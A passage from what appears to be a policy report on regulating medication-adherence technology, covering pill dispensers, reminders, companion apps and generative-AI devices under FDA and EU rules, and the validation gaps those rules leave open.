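| The power fails | A battery keeps the machine running for a time, and the patient can remove the medicines by hand | Walter takes several doses at once |
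| The internet router fails | The system reports errors in real time | The report cannot leave the house |
| Walter leaves the tablets by the sink | None | The history shows a dose released on time |

The FDA's recommended tests end when the medicine reaches the tray. That is reasonable for a device that delivers medicines, but a clinic should not read the device's delivery history as a record of doses taken. Adding a camera to check whether Walter swallowed the tablets would create a function that these tests don't cover.

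#### Reminders

The FDA expressly excludes medication reminders from the dispenser category. It classifies them as daily activity assist devices, which are in class I and generally do not need FDA clearance before sale. This light regulation makes sense for an alarm that rings at 8 am whatever the patient does, but it makes less sense for one that relies on a camera to detect whether the patient took a dose, because a false "missed" result could prompt the patient to repeat it.

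### Companion apps and generative AI

Drug companies increasingly offer apps alongside their medicines, and the FDA (2026) published final guidance on these in October. An app connected to a device, such as an asthma inhaler, should generally appear on the drug's official label. A standalone app, such as a dose reminder, should appear only if the company can show that patients need it to use the medicine safely and effectively, or that the app has a meaningful clinical benefit.

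This gives companies a reason to run proper trials. DOT Diary's trial, for example, found no sign that the app made men take more pills, so it would provide little support for a claim of clinical benefit. Most of what a companion app displays will count as promotional material. The FDA wants this information to be accurate and evidence-based, but does not explain in its announcement how a company should check a dose count.

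Rules for generative AI, which writes its own answers, are at an earlier stage. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August asking for comments on how to assess generative AI devices before and after sale. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's approach as judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The business group supports this approach but wants the FDA to make clear that exempt software stays exempt.

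The two scales would suit adherence software well. A chatbot that reminds a patient about a statin acts with little independence, and a mistake rarely matters much. One that tells a patient to take a missed anticoagulant dose could cause a bleed. The consequences depend on the drug as well as the software, so a company might need stricter checks when it adds a riskier medicine to the same chatbot.

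Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans to publish draft guidance on generative AI in the fiscal year ending September 2027. It also wants to finalise its January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their use. In the meantime, some digital devices can reach patients through the TEMPO pilot, which is linked to Medicare's ACCESS model.

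### Health-record rules and the European approach

Certified health-record software must show users how its predictive tools work and perform, but this requirement, which is separate from the FDA's device rules, is due to lapse around the end of 2026. Doctors could still get some of the same information because the FDA, under its independent-review criterion, recommends describing a program's inputs and validation results. But the recommendation is for companies that want an exemption for their software, and they can choose another way to let doctors check it. Companies also usually decide for themselves whether their software is exempt. Asked at the March town hall how to prove that doctors can review a recommendation, Deoras said the FDA had no specific advice on which usability tests would show this. The FDA may ask for test results if it doubts that a product is exempt.

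The European Union has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that provides information for treatment decisions normally belongs in class IIa or higher, and an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. A refill-based score that the FDA would not regulate could therefore need outside assessment in Europe. Software that only stores the score would generally not be a device in either place.

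AI in a device that needs this assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Its maker will have to state its accuracy in the instructions and design it so that people can oversee it. The act specifically mentions automation bias as something they should be aware of, and doesn't limit this to urgent decisions.

The AI Act originally required these duties to begin for medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. In December, it proposed simplifying the device rules, including how they classify software. Europe's rules may therefore become somewhat more lenient, though they currently require more outside review than the American ones.

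### What the rules do not require

None of these rules requires adherence software to be checked against drug levels in blood or urine. An FDA reviewer or a notified body could ask for that comparison for a particular product, but the company could also propose a weaker reference standard, such as human review of the same videos for software that checks swallowing, or later refills for a risk score.

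The FDA is right not to demand blood tests for every product, because they are expensive, some drugs leave the body too quickly, and a reminder app doesn't need them. But a company that wants its software's results to influence treatment could start with a modest study. If it tested 60 patients whom the software classed as adherent, and all 60 had the drug in their urine, the true share of such patients without the drug would probably be below 5%. This would not prove that the patients took every dose, but it would rule out the most serious failure, which is software that often classes patients as adherent when they have none of the drug in their bodies.

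The rules also do not require companies to disclose over-reporting and under-reporting separately for adherence products. A company could meet Europe's requirement to state accuracy with a single percentage, which can hide the difference between the two.

They also don't require a clinic to keep the video or dose log used for each assessment, even for a short time. A regulator could require a small random sample of recordings, like the one suggested for VARP, as a condition of selling software that assesses swallowing videos.
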